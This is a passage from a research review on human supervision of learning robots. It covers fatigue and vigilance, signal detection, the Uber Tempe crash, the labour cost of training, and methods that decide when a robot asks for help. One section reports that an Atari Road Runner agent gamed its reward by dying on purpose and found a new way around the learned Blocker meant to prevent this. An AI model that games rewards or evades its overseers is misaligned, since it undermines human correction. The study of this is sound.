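Experience also matters. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* studied 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators as they supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Each person saw the same four recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. They could intervene once per recording by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

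Novices intervened early, relying on obvious signs such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover on its own and often said they intervened because it was navigating inefficiently. After the waypoint, robots helped by experienced or intermediate operators explored significantly more of the tunnels than robots left alone, but robots helped by novices did not. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while the intermediates averaged 4.2.

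Waiting was not always the better choice. In one scenario, the robot worked well until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake, and on average the robot did better without human help.

These differences are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The study included only five experienced operators, and the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. Allowing only one intervention may also have encouraged people to save it. In ordinary supervision, an operator can give a small correction, watch the result and step in again.

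### What simulated supervisors leave out

How much human work a method seems to need can depend heavily on the simulated supervisor. *Q-OIL* ranks six training methods by their success with four real people on two simulated tasks. The progress model reproduced this order exactly. A rule based on the current action favoured HG-DAgger, while random interventions favoured HIL-SERL. A perfect match among six methods is unlikely to be luck, but the order could change with other participants or tasks.

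HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods when the simulated supervisor always completed the task, but with weaker supervisors it fell behind *Q-OIL*, a training method that treats corrections as suggestions to explore. Someone who tested HG-DAgger only with a perfect supervisor could therefore badly underestimate how many human corrections it would need in practice.

Researchers sometimes set the amount of human work in advance. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted the effort constant c to keep interventions below 30 per cent of the time. This allows a controlled comparison of learning methods, but it cannot show how often a person would find it worthwhile to step in.

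Even *Q-OIL*'s supervisor, which is based on human recordings, leaves out some of the work, because it draws the length of each takeover from the shortest three quarters of those in the human data. If four takeovers last 5, 10, 15 and 50 steps, leaving out the longest cuts the average from 20 steps to 10. Like the simulated supervisor in *RLIF*, it also does not tire during training, so it can keep supplying timely corrections when a tired person would give them late or miss them.

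## Do supervisors tire of watching, and what do they miss?

In 1943, the British military commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Participants watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research, reports that in his results, published in 1948, accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

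Psychologists call this decline over time on watch the *vigilance decrement*. It affects speed as well as accuracy. In an experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours. The display always showed sixteen targets, and ten times in each half-hour a readout changed in a way that participants had to report. They took significantly longer to notice these changes as the session went on. If a person supervising a robot slows down like this, they will take over late even when they miss nothing.

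*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance typically stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15. Most of the robot training runs by Luo and colleagues in 2024 took at least an hour, so operators who followed this pattern would have done much of their supervising after the drop. But the pattern is a group average, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow it closely, so a fixed time limit would be too short for some supervisors and too long for others.

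Some researchers doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create it by imposing a dull task on people who have no reason to care about the result. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people inspecting mammograms, where a miss could cost a life, showed no decline in their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue. But they also cite declines in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulation of sentry duty in which soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours and fired at silhouettes that popped up. The soldiers became slower to spot the silhouettes, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

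### Why attention fades

Psychologists disagree about whether watching is too demanding or not demanding enough. According to the *resource depletion* account, continuous watching uses up limited mental capacity faster than a person can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance fell further when the task was harder, and further still when participants were short of sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes another experiment, in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember spatial positions as they watched.

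People also find watching hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews studies in which people rated the workload of watching near the top of the NASA-TLX questionnaire's scale, and generally higher than that of mental arithmetic. In one of these studies, reported fatigue more than doubled during a 40-minute watch.

According to *underload* theories, a monotonous task bores people, who then begin to respond automatically or think about something else. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and reported more stray thoughts as time passed. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that early underload theories could not easily explain why watching feels so tiring, but theories based on mind-wandering can.

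In a third group of theories, people keep their capacity for attention but stop directing it at the task. In the *resource-control* account, the mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps it on task weakens over time. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests this account and reports that vigilance and executive control decline together. But the link may be weak. Hemmerich and colleagues report a small correlation between the two declines in one study and no decline in control in another.

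*Opportunity-cost* theories add motivation to the explanation, proposing that people keep weighing the value of watching against whatever else they could be doing. Offering a reward partway through a watch improves performance, which suggests that some capacity remained. But the improvement is brief, which a depletion theorist could take as evidence that little capacity was left.

These explanations could all be partly right. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, concludes that several causes often operate together, to different degrees in different situations. Someone supervising a robot might be overloaded during a first hour of difficult corrections, then bored during a second hour in which the robot rarely fails.

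### Missing more by responding less

A supervisor who misses more failures may have become worse at recognising them, or may now need a stronger impression of trouble before taking over. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the supervisor has some impression of trouble at each moment, whether weak or strong, and takes over when it exceeds a cut-off. The impression is stronger on average when the robot is failing, but a normal movement can look alarming and a failure can look harmless.

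*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions for failing and normal behaviour, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher criterion means that the supervisor needs stronger evidence before acting. Both can be calculated from the *hit rate*, the share of failures that prompt a takeover, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of normal moments that do:

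d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Suppose a supervisor's performance changes like this during a session:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that prompt a takeover | 90% | 70% |
| Failures missed | 10% | 30% |
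| Normal moments that prompt a takeover | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The supervisor can still tell good behaviour from bad almost as well as before, but is much more reluctant to intervene and misses three times as many failures. Needless takeovers have fallen, so the supervision would seem to have improved if they were the only measure.

The simulated supervisor in *RLIF* cannot change in this way, because a single number sets both rates, and no value of that number makes one rate 70 per cent and the other 1 per cent.

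Looking away produces a different pattern. If the same supervisor paid no attention for 22 per cent of the time and performed as before for the rest, hits would fall to 70 per cent, but false alarms would fall only to 3.9 per cent. The formulas would give a sensitivity of 2.29 and a criterion of 0.62. An analyst would conclude that the supervisor had become less perceptive and more cautious, when in fact the supervisor had been looking at something else for part of the time.

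Researchers still dispute how much of the vigilance decrement comes from a loss of sensitivity and how much from growing caution about reporting a target. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, by 0.73 standard deviations on average. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many vigilance tasks are too easy to produce false alarms. If the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it can barely fall, so growing caution shows up only as fewer hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. When they added misleading items that did provoke false alarms, and compared responses to these with responses to the real targets, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the growing caution remained.

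More recent analyses also estimate lapses, moments when a person fails to respond however obvious the signal is. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. But when another group applied their method to a large existing dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The evidence is therefore strongest for greater caution, followed by more lapses and then lower sensitivity.

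### Why a better policy can be harder to supervise

When failures are rare, an ambiguous movement is more likely to be harmless, so a sensible supervisor should demand stronger evidence before taking over. For a supervisor who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as:

c = (1 / d′) × ln[(normal moments / failures) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

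Suppose d′ is 2.9 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If one moment in ten is a failure, the best criterion is 0.76, and the supervisor catches 76 per cent of failures. If the policy improves until only one moment in a hundred is a failure, the best criterion rises to 1.58, and the supervisor catches 45 per cent, despite being neither tired nor careless.

The better robot is still safer overall, but missed failures decline less than failures do. Over 1,000 moments, failures fall from 100 to 10, while missed failures fall from about 24 to between five and six, a factor of only about four. In human-gated training, an unchallenged failure can enter the data as acceptable behaviour, so more than half of the remaining failures would now carry the wrong label. Each mislabelled failure is also harder to replace, since rare failures take a lot of labour to collect.

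In the same formula, giving misses more weight than needless takeovers counteracts the shift. If a miss is 11 times as bad as a needless takeover, the best criterion at one failure in a hundred returns to 0.76. Telling supervisors that needless takeovers do little harm should therefore help, provided that is true. It is less true for methods that treat every takeover as a sign of a mistake.

People do respond to rarity in roughly this way, though less precisely. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for one that was slightly larger. Targets appeared on between 2 and 36 per cent of trials. When targets were more common, participants correctly reported more of them and raised more false alarms. Over time, participants became more cautious, especially when targets were rare, but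 their sensitivity did not change.

Expectations may explain the change over time. Craig analysed 30 studies in 1978 and found that people tend to begin by reporting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Someone supervising a robot has to keep relearning that rate as the policy improves. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who practise with frequent signals later do better than people who practise with rare ones, even when signals have become rare. A new supervisor might therefore benefit from starting with a poor policy, or with recordings that contain many failures.

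### Reliable machines and bored operators

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it has usually been right. A complacent operator need not be tired, but fatigue and complacency can reinforce each other. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers whose vigilance has declined are more likely to stop monitoring an automated car and do something else.

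In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues studied what operators do when a remote system needs very little input. Nine students each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles in two four-hour sessions. Each session had only six targets to find, and the required work took up 2.1 per cent of the time. Participants could eat, read, talk or use a laptop.

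Participants kept themselves busy with the vehicles for 14.6 per cent of the time, about seven times as much as necessary. The researchers judged from video recordings that participants gave the system their full attention 64 per cent of the time and ignored it 12 per cent of the time. They were less attentive in the second session, when full attention averaged 58 per cent. Several said that they knew the system by then and could watch it less while still feeling that they were meeting their objectives. They may have been right rather than complacent, since performance did not differ significantly between the sessions.

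The participants were probably more attentive than most operators would be. They scored low on a test of proneness to boredom, and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card. In an earlier study of the same kind of work, people ignored the system 44 per cent of the time. One of them was distracted for about 45 per cent of the session and still came second, scoring close to the winner, who was distracted for 10 per cent. Looking away does little harm when a vehicle can wait several minutes for instructions, but much more when a gripper is about to crush something.

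The shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that reliability does not always make people passive. But the experiment lasted only 64 attempts, and complacency may take weeks of trouble-free operation to develop.

### A missed intervention in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator whose job was to take over if the system failed. The operator had been operating it for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

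The car's sensors detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) reports the investigators' finding that the operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

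About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It avoided extreme braking or steering and began to slow the car gradually, Rappler reported. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, it alerted the operator only a second later, and the operator grabbed the wheel. At 40 miles per hour, its speed when the software recognised the danger, the car would have covered about 100 metres in the 5.6 seconds after detection, of which three or four metres remained after the alert.

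The software had information that could have prompted the operator to look up, but it was designed to rely on her to notice the problem. Volvo's emergency braking and driver-alertness functions did not operate while Uber's computer was driving. Fortune reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one, while some other companies used two.

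The crash clearly shows that a supervisor's presence does not guarantee supervision, but it is weaker evidence for the vigilance decrement. Nineteen minutes is long enough for attention to decline in laboratory tasks, but the supervisor was watching a video and had stopped monitoring altogether, and nobody measured how well she had been monitoring at the start of the drive. In signal detection terms, this was a lapse, so neither better eyesight nor a lower criterion would have helped.

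### From other monitoring tasks to robot training

None of the experiments on time, rarity or boredom described above involved a robot that was learning from its supervisor. The claim that people become less vigilant while training robots is therefore an extrapolation from experiments involving clocks, radar screens, sentry posts and vehicles.

Some features of robot training should make the problem milder. Taking over every few minutes gives the supervisor regular breaks from watching, as do the resets that end many attempts. Failures are also common early in training, whereas submarines in the Bay of Biscay were rare. Other features could make the problem worse. Failures become rarer as the session goes on and the supervisor tires, and both changes make misses more likely. The supervisor also has to judge whether a slow or clumsy movement will end badly, which is harder than spotting a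 double jump of a pointer. The laboratory results probably apply best to the late stages of training and to the monitoring of robots already at work, where interventions are rare.

Researchers could test whether supervisors tire by inserting scripted failures at known moments in a training session and comparing the share caught in the first and last half-hours. They would also need to count takeovers during normal behaviour, because a supervisor might catch fewer failures from being reluctant to take over rather than tired.

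### Predicting a decline

If a computer could detect declining vigilance in real time, the supervisor could stop before missing anything. Prendez (2026) tried to predict this decline in 23 healthcare workers for a University of Washington dissertation, *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*. The workers wore a wristband that recorded heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature, while another device tracked their eyes. In 38 sessions, some after poor sleep, they responded as quickly as possible to a red dot. They also judged whether 60 heart traces showed signs of a heart attack.

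Better sleep the night before and a warmer room, within a range of 19.5 to 24 degrees, predicted faster reactions to the dot. Four models that used averages for the whole session predicted reaction time with a typical error of 29 to 31 milliseconds. A fifth model, which followed changes from minute to minute, had a typical error of 17 milliseconds, but its advantage is uncertain because the models' errors did not differ significantly in size in a statistical test. On the heart traces, the fifth model had the largest typical error, at 1.37 seconds. Prendez favours it because its errors varied less.

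A robotics laboratory could easily ask supervisors how they slept, but using wristband data to decide when they should stop would be premature. The models predicted how fast people responded, and a supervisor who responds quickly to an obvious dot can still miss a subtle failure.

### Breaks, rotation and alerts

Breaks have the longest record of success. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline, as could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched for double jumps while responding to occasional flashes of light. They detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly as time passed, but both effects were much smaller when they were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. A person supervising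 a robot could take such breaks between attempts with almost no downside, as long as the robot waits.

Rotation gives one supervisor a break while another watches. The one-hour limit that researchers proposed for sentries supports short shifts, but their experiment measured the decline and did not test rotation. The half-hour drop in Mackworth's data would suggest even shorter turns. But at each change of shift, the new supervisor has to learn how the robot has been behaving. If only one person is available, alternating between watching and other work, such as labelling, might provide some of the same relief.

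Prendez also reviewed 52 studies of ways to maintain vigilance and identified 18 types, from caffeine and chewing gum to electrical stimulation of the brain. Only two of the studies tested breaks. Prendez rates breaks, caffeine, sugary drinks, gum and meditation as highly *sustainable*, meaning that they are practical to keep using without special equipment or help. The review excluded studies that found no significant effect on vigilance, so it cannot show how often each method fails.

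Alerts have had mixed results. Mkrtchyan and colleagues played chimes through headphones during one of each participant's two sessions, on a schedule unrelated to events in the simulation. The chimes produced no significant overall change in attention or performance, and some participants were confused about why the system was alerting them when they were already working. The most distracted participant seemed to benefit, scoring above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. However, his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was his first.

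An alert linked to a real event is easier to understand. In a driving simulator, Prendez had 36 people take part in a virtual meeting while the car drove itself towards roadworks where they had to take over. Half saw a yellow icon and heard two beeps 15 seconds beforehand. The other half saw a red icon and heard continuous beeping six seconds beforehand, and they responded significantly faster. However, the warnings differed in timing, colour and sound, and people with 15 seconds had less reason to hurry. Since everyone received a warning, the experiment also cannot show how drivers would have done without one. A useful comparison for robot supervisors would measure whether they recovered the situation, since a fast response can still come too late or make things worse.

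## How much human labour does the training take?

Breaks and short shifts can make each hour of watching more reliable, but they don't reduce the number of hours, which depends largely on how often the agent makes a mistake worth correcting. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to work out the number of hours in *Trial without Error*, where they tried to train programs to play Atari games without ever making certain mistakes.

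### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

A person watches the screen as the learning program proposes each action. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the program receives a penalty instead of the game's reward. The computer stores every proposed action with a label for whether the person blocked it. A neural network, which Saunders and colleagues call the Blocker, then learns to predict these labels. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from training, it permanently replaces the person.

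Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer needed no skill at the game, because a last-moment change of action could prevent any of these. Two of the researchers oversaw the training for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

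Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not reach the goal of zero.

Road Runner was harder partly because the program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by struggling with the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and staying there until the Coyote caught it. The Blocker's training data probably contained few examples of this behaviour.

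The Blocker also has to stay in place. In a comparison, the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, and the programs never stopped causing them. Even after mastering Pong, a program attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes. The rate fell substantially only when the researchers switched off learning, which suggests that the program kept forgetting what it had learned to avoid.

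### A formula for the hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Nearly all of that time went on observations in which nothing was wrong.

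The total was this low because the program was bad at avoiding the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Programs of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would have needed at least a year to oversee that many frames.

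These estimates reflect the learning algorithms of 2017, which needed far more experience than current ones. Faster learning does not necessarily save labour, though, because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a program that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes also stops producing examples of them.

The same reasoning applies to corrections of a robot. The hours of watching are the number of corrections needed multiplied by the average time between them:

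| One correction needed every | Watching for 500 corrections | If the supervisor misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83 hours | 119 hours |
| 10 hours | 5,000 hours | 7,143 hours |

5,000 hours is two and a half years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A real project would move from the first row towards the second as its policy improved, and the share of misses would probably rise, since people overlook rare events more often.

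Deliberately making failures more frequent can reduce the hours of human labour. In Space Invaders, after the overseer blocked a program from shooting the left-hand barrier, the program stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the others. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples of the remaining barriers would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

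*Mulligan* applies the idea to real objects on a table. For one policy with an overall success rate of 86 per cent, 95 per cent of the failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. The policy therefore failed about 53 per cent of the time in that quarter and 1 per cent elsewhere. Collecting 500 failures would take around 3,600 attempts from evenly chosen positions, but about 940 from the difficult quarter. The reduction is smaller in practice because *Mulligan* uses 50 test attempts per round to find the difficult positions, and a person has to place the objects for those too. The method also spends part of each round on positions that nobody has tried, because practising only known failures won't reveal new ones.

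### When silence counts as approval

In some training methods, a missed intervention does more damage than just losing one correction. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such method, Expert Intervention Learning, which treats states in which the person did not intervene as good. Bad states begin shortly before a takeover and end shortly before the person hands back control. Other methods copy the robot's actions when the person does not intervene, but weight them differently from human actions. Korkmaz and Bıyık object that these earlier methods do not model why the person chose not to intervene.

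Suppose that 2 per cent of states need a takeover and the supervisor misses 30 per cent of these. If the supervisor never takes over needlessly, they leave 98.6 per cent of states alone. About 0.6 per cent of those, or one in 164, are wrongly marked as acceptable.

All the errors fall among the few states that matter most, and 30 per cent of the dangerous states carry the wrong label, so an error rate that would be harmless in many datasets can do harm here. If the misses are random, each kind of dangerous state still has more correct labels than wrong ones, and the policy can probably learn to avoid it. If the misses have a common cause, the result can be much worse. For example, if they all involve a peg tilted away from the supervisor's camera, and such tilts make up 0.8 per cent of states, three quarters of the tilts would be labelled acceptable. More data from the same camera would not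 help.

The damage from a missed intervention also depends on what the method learns from. HG-DAgger uses only the steps a person controls, so a miss leaves a gap in its data but adds no false label. A method that scores whole attempts can detect a miss only if the attempt later fails. It overlooks errors that happen not to cause a failure, and damage that the success test doesn't cover, such as a scratched table when the test checks only the peg.

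Saunders and colleagues found by accident that a few wrong labels can matter a lot. After the Road Runner program got past the early Blocker, they spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They give no breakdown of the mistakes, so missed blocks may explain only part of the improvement. Still, it is hard to think of a more efficient use of a supervisor's time. To avoid rechecking every frame, they looked for those where the Blocker disagreed with the human label, a technique that would also suit robot data.

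Sometimes a supervisor sees the problem and deliberately does nothing. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives operators a procedure for training a robot by reinforcement learning. They complete the task by hand for the first three to five attempts. After that, they let the robot explore until time runs out if it goes badly off course, and demonstrate the whole task again only after five failures in a row. The participants in *Q-OIL* also tended to wait until progress had stalled before intervening. Treating inaction in these cases as approval would mislabel the data even if the supervisor were perfectly attentive.

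### The human work behind π∗0.6

Recent robots need much less experience than the Atari programs did, but people still do a lot of the work. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a vision-language-action (VLA) policy to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *π∗0.6* that the system relies on people to label the outcome of attempts, intervene, and reset the scene.

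Much of the training depends on the labels. A value function learns from them to predict how many steps remain before success, and the software uses its predictions to judge which of the robot's actions helped. The software therefore doesn't treat the robot's actions as good just because nobody intervened, but it does treat human corrections as good, on the assumption that experts always correct well. That assumption is doubtful, since 30 to 48 per cent of the corrections in *Q-OIL*, depending on the participant, had no higher estimated value than the robot's own action. Amin and colleagues themselves warn that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections, because taking over disrupts the task.

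They report the following numbers of attempts, in addition to the initial demonstrations:

| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | none |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

The box figures come from the main text, but an appendix describes the 600 attempts as demonstrations, which would mean far more human steering. The two accounts also differ on a test of whether the method could stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down. According to the main text, the policy learned to avoid this without any interventions, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections. Any labour estimate based on the paper depends on which account is right.

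The number of attempts is also a poor measure of human hours. If each of the 1,920 box attempts took the ten minutes allowed in tests, the total would be 320 hours of robot time across three robots. The human hours could be lower, because an expert monitored only some attempts, or higher once labelling and resets are included.

Training on this experience more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved their failure rates. The robot could make espresso for 13 hours straight. But if each drink took the 200 seconds allowed in tests and one in ten failed, somebody would still have to deal with nearly two failures an hour.

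Training on T-shirts used no corrections because the demonstrators found it hard to correct a robot that had become almost as fast as they were.

### EXPO-FT and the meaning of zero

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter training. The system starts with a VLA policy and improves it through reinforcement learning while an operator watches and corrects it with a 3D mouse. On eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball, the policy succeeded in all 30 test attempts. Training took 14 to 35 minutes of robot data per task, averaging 19. The operator intervened often at first, but the intervention rate fell to zero as the policy learned.

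The minutes don't include everything the operator did. They closely match the number of control steps at ten per second, so they appear to exclude resets and pauses for computation. People also recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations for each task beforehand. In three of the tasks, a person reset the scene after every attempt, and in others when something went wrong, such as the egg landing outside the pan. Simple programmed rules determined whether training attempts had succeeded, so people didn't have to label them, but someone had to write and check the rules for each task.

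Dong and colleagues also trained with half the interventions, or none, on two of the tasks. The policy still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more robot time. They suggest balancing interventions against robot time according to the operator's availability. This works well if the robot can run alone, but if a person has to stay in the room to reset the scene, fewer interventions could mean a longer working day.

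Thirty successes in thirty trials also do not show that a policy is reliable, because one that fails 5 per cent of the time would pass such a test about one time in five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it needs help less than once every 10 hours, a robot would have to run for about 30 hours without help, assuming that failures occur independently at a constant rate. Someone would have to watch those hours or check them afterwards.

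Training times also depend on how much the scene varies. In HIL-SERL's cable-clipping task, the object's starting position varied by only 4 centimetres. *Mulligan* tested HIL-SERL in simulation on fitting a square nut onto a peg, and it reached 94 per cent success when the starting positions varied little and 2 per cent when they varied widely. Labour figures from a narrow setup are therefore a poor guide to how much labour it would take to train a robot for a kitchen.

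### Fewer interventions, same hours

A falling intervention rate is good evidence that a policy is improving, provided the supervisor's standards and the difficulty of the task stay the same. It is much weaker evidence that labour is falling. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that the share of steps under human control fell from 15–20 per cent early in training to 0–3 per cent near the end. One trained operator supervised all the runs. In an hour of training, a fall from 18 to 2 per cent would cut steering from about 11 minutes to one but raise watching from about 49 minutes to 59, so the operator would still be occupied for the full hour.

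As with HIL-SERL, part of the decline in the intervention rate can come from the procedure. If operators complete the first few attempts entirely by hand and then hold back while the robot explores, the rate falls from 100 per cent before the robot has learned anything.

Automating the corrections has the same limitation. An earlier version of *UniIntervene++* used a second learned agent to detect unproductive behaviour and guide the robot back, which reduced human interventions by 57 per cent. The labour saved could be 57 per cent or almost none, depending on whether the operator can leave. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant vigilance is the bottleneck, because fatigue and cost limit how long people can train a robot and on what scale.

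Attended time sometimes costs little extra. *Mulligan* assumes that an operator already oversees the robot while it does useful work, so training data is a by-product. With the operator's help, the robot completed 98 per cent of its tasks during data collection. A factory that would employ the operator anyway can reasonably treat much of this labour as free. If a laboratory hires someone only to train the robot, its costs fall only when the operator can safely do something else between interventions.

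## How can a robot decide when to ask for help?

A supervisor can safely do other work only if the robot asks for help before it fails. The robot needs a sign of trouble that it can compute on its own, because checking whether the supervisor would act differently means interrupting the supervisor. Researchers developed the best-known rules for when to ask between 2016 and 2021 as variants of DAgger, and each new one addressed a fault in an earlier one.

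### Predicting disagreement

In DAgger, the supervisor must supply an action for every state, which soon exhausts a human driver, according to *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016). The paper's alternative, SafeDAgger, adds a second neural network, the *safety policy*, which predicts from the camera image whether the driving policy would steer very differently from the supervisor.

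To train the safety policy, Zhang and Cho compared the driving policy's steering with the supervisor's in recorded frames. They labelled a frame unsafe if the squared difference exceeded 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. About a fifth of the initial frames were unsafe by this threshold. During later training, the driving policy keeps control as long as the safety policy predicts that it agrees with the supervisor. Otherwise the supervisor drives, and the computer adds only those frames to the training data. It then retrains both networks.

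Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing-car simulator, where a safety policy decided when to call on the supervisor. With this help, a driving policy trained only by behaviour cloning completed the test laps. The supervisor drove 7.11 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the driving policy completed the laps without the supervisor. It learned faster than a policy trained with DAgger on the same number of frames, probably because its frames came from harder situations. Judging by sample images, the safety policy reacted mainly to other cars and sharp bends.

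The supervisor in these tests was a program that could take over instantly. A person needs some warning, so Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. One second might be enough for a driver whose hands are already on the wheel, but not for someone working in another window on their computer.

### Measuring doubt

Disagreement is an imperfect sign of danger. A steering error that would be harmless on an empty road could cause a crash beside a wall, so a robot with a single disagreement threshold asks for help too often in open space and too rarely near obstacles. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore added a second measure, called *doubt*.

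EnsembleDAgger measures uncertainty by training several neural networks on the same task and calculating the variance of their proposed actions. The networks tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and to differ elsewhere, where the data do little to constrain them. The method lets the policy act only if the variance is low and the networks' average action is close to the supervisor's.

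High variance means that a situation is unfamiliar, but not necessarily dangerous. Menda and colleagues connect the two by assuming that experts stay away from danger. If a skilled driver rarely goes near a wall, the recordings contain few views from beside one, so an unfamiliar view is more likely to be risky.

The two rules were compared on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Both rules let the learner act in the same number of states. The states allowed by the doubt rule clustered around the training data, while those allowed by the disagreement rule were scattered across the possible angles and speeds, including dangerous regions where the learner matched the supervisor by chance.

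On a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged animal learned to run, the doubt rule produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training. Using both rules together made training safer still, but improved the learner only slightly, and at only one of the five settings.

EnsembleDAgger does not reduce the supervisor's work, and Menda and colleagues did not intend it to. The supervisor acts when doubt is high, and even when doubt is low the computer needs the supervisor's action to check for disagreement. A program can easily supply these actions, and the supervisor was a program in both experiments. The computer can apply the doubt rule without a supervisor, though, and ThriftyDAgger later adopted that rule.

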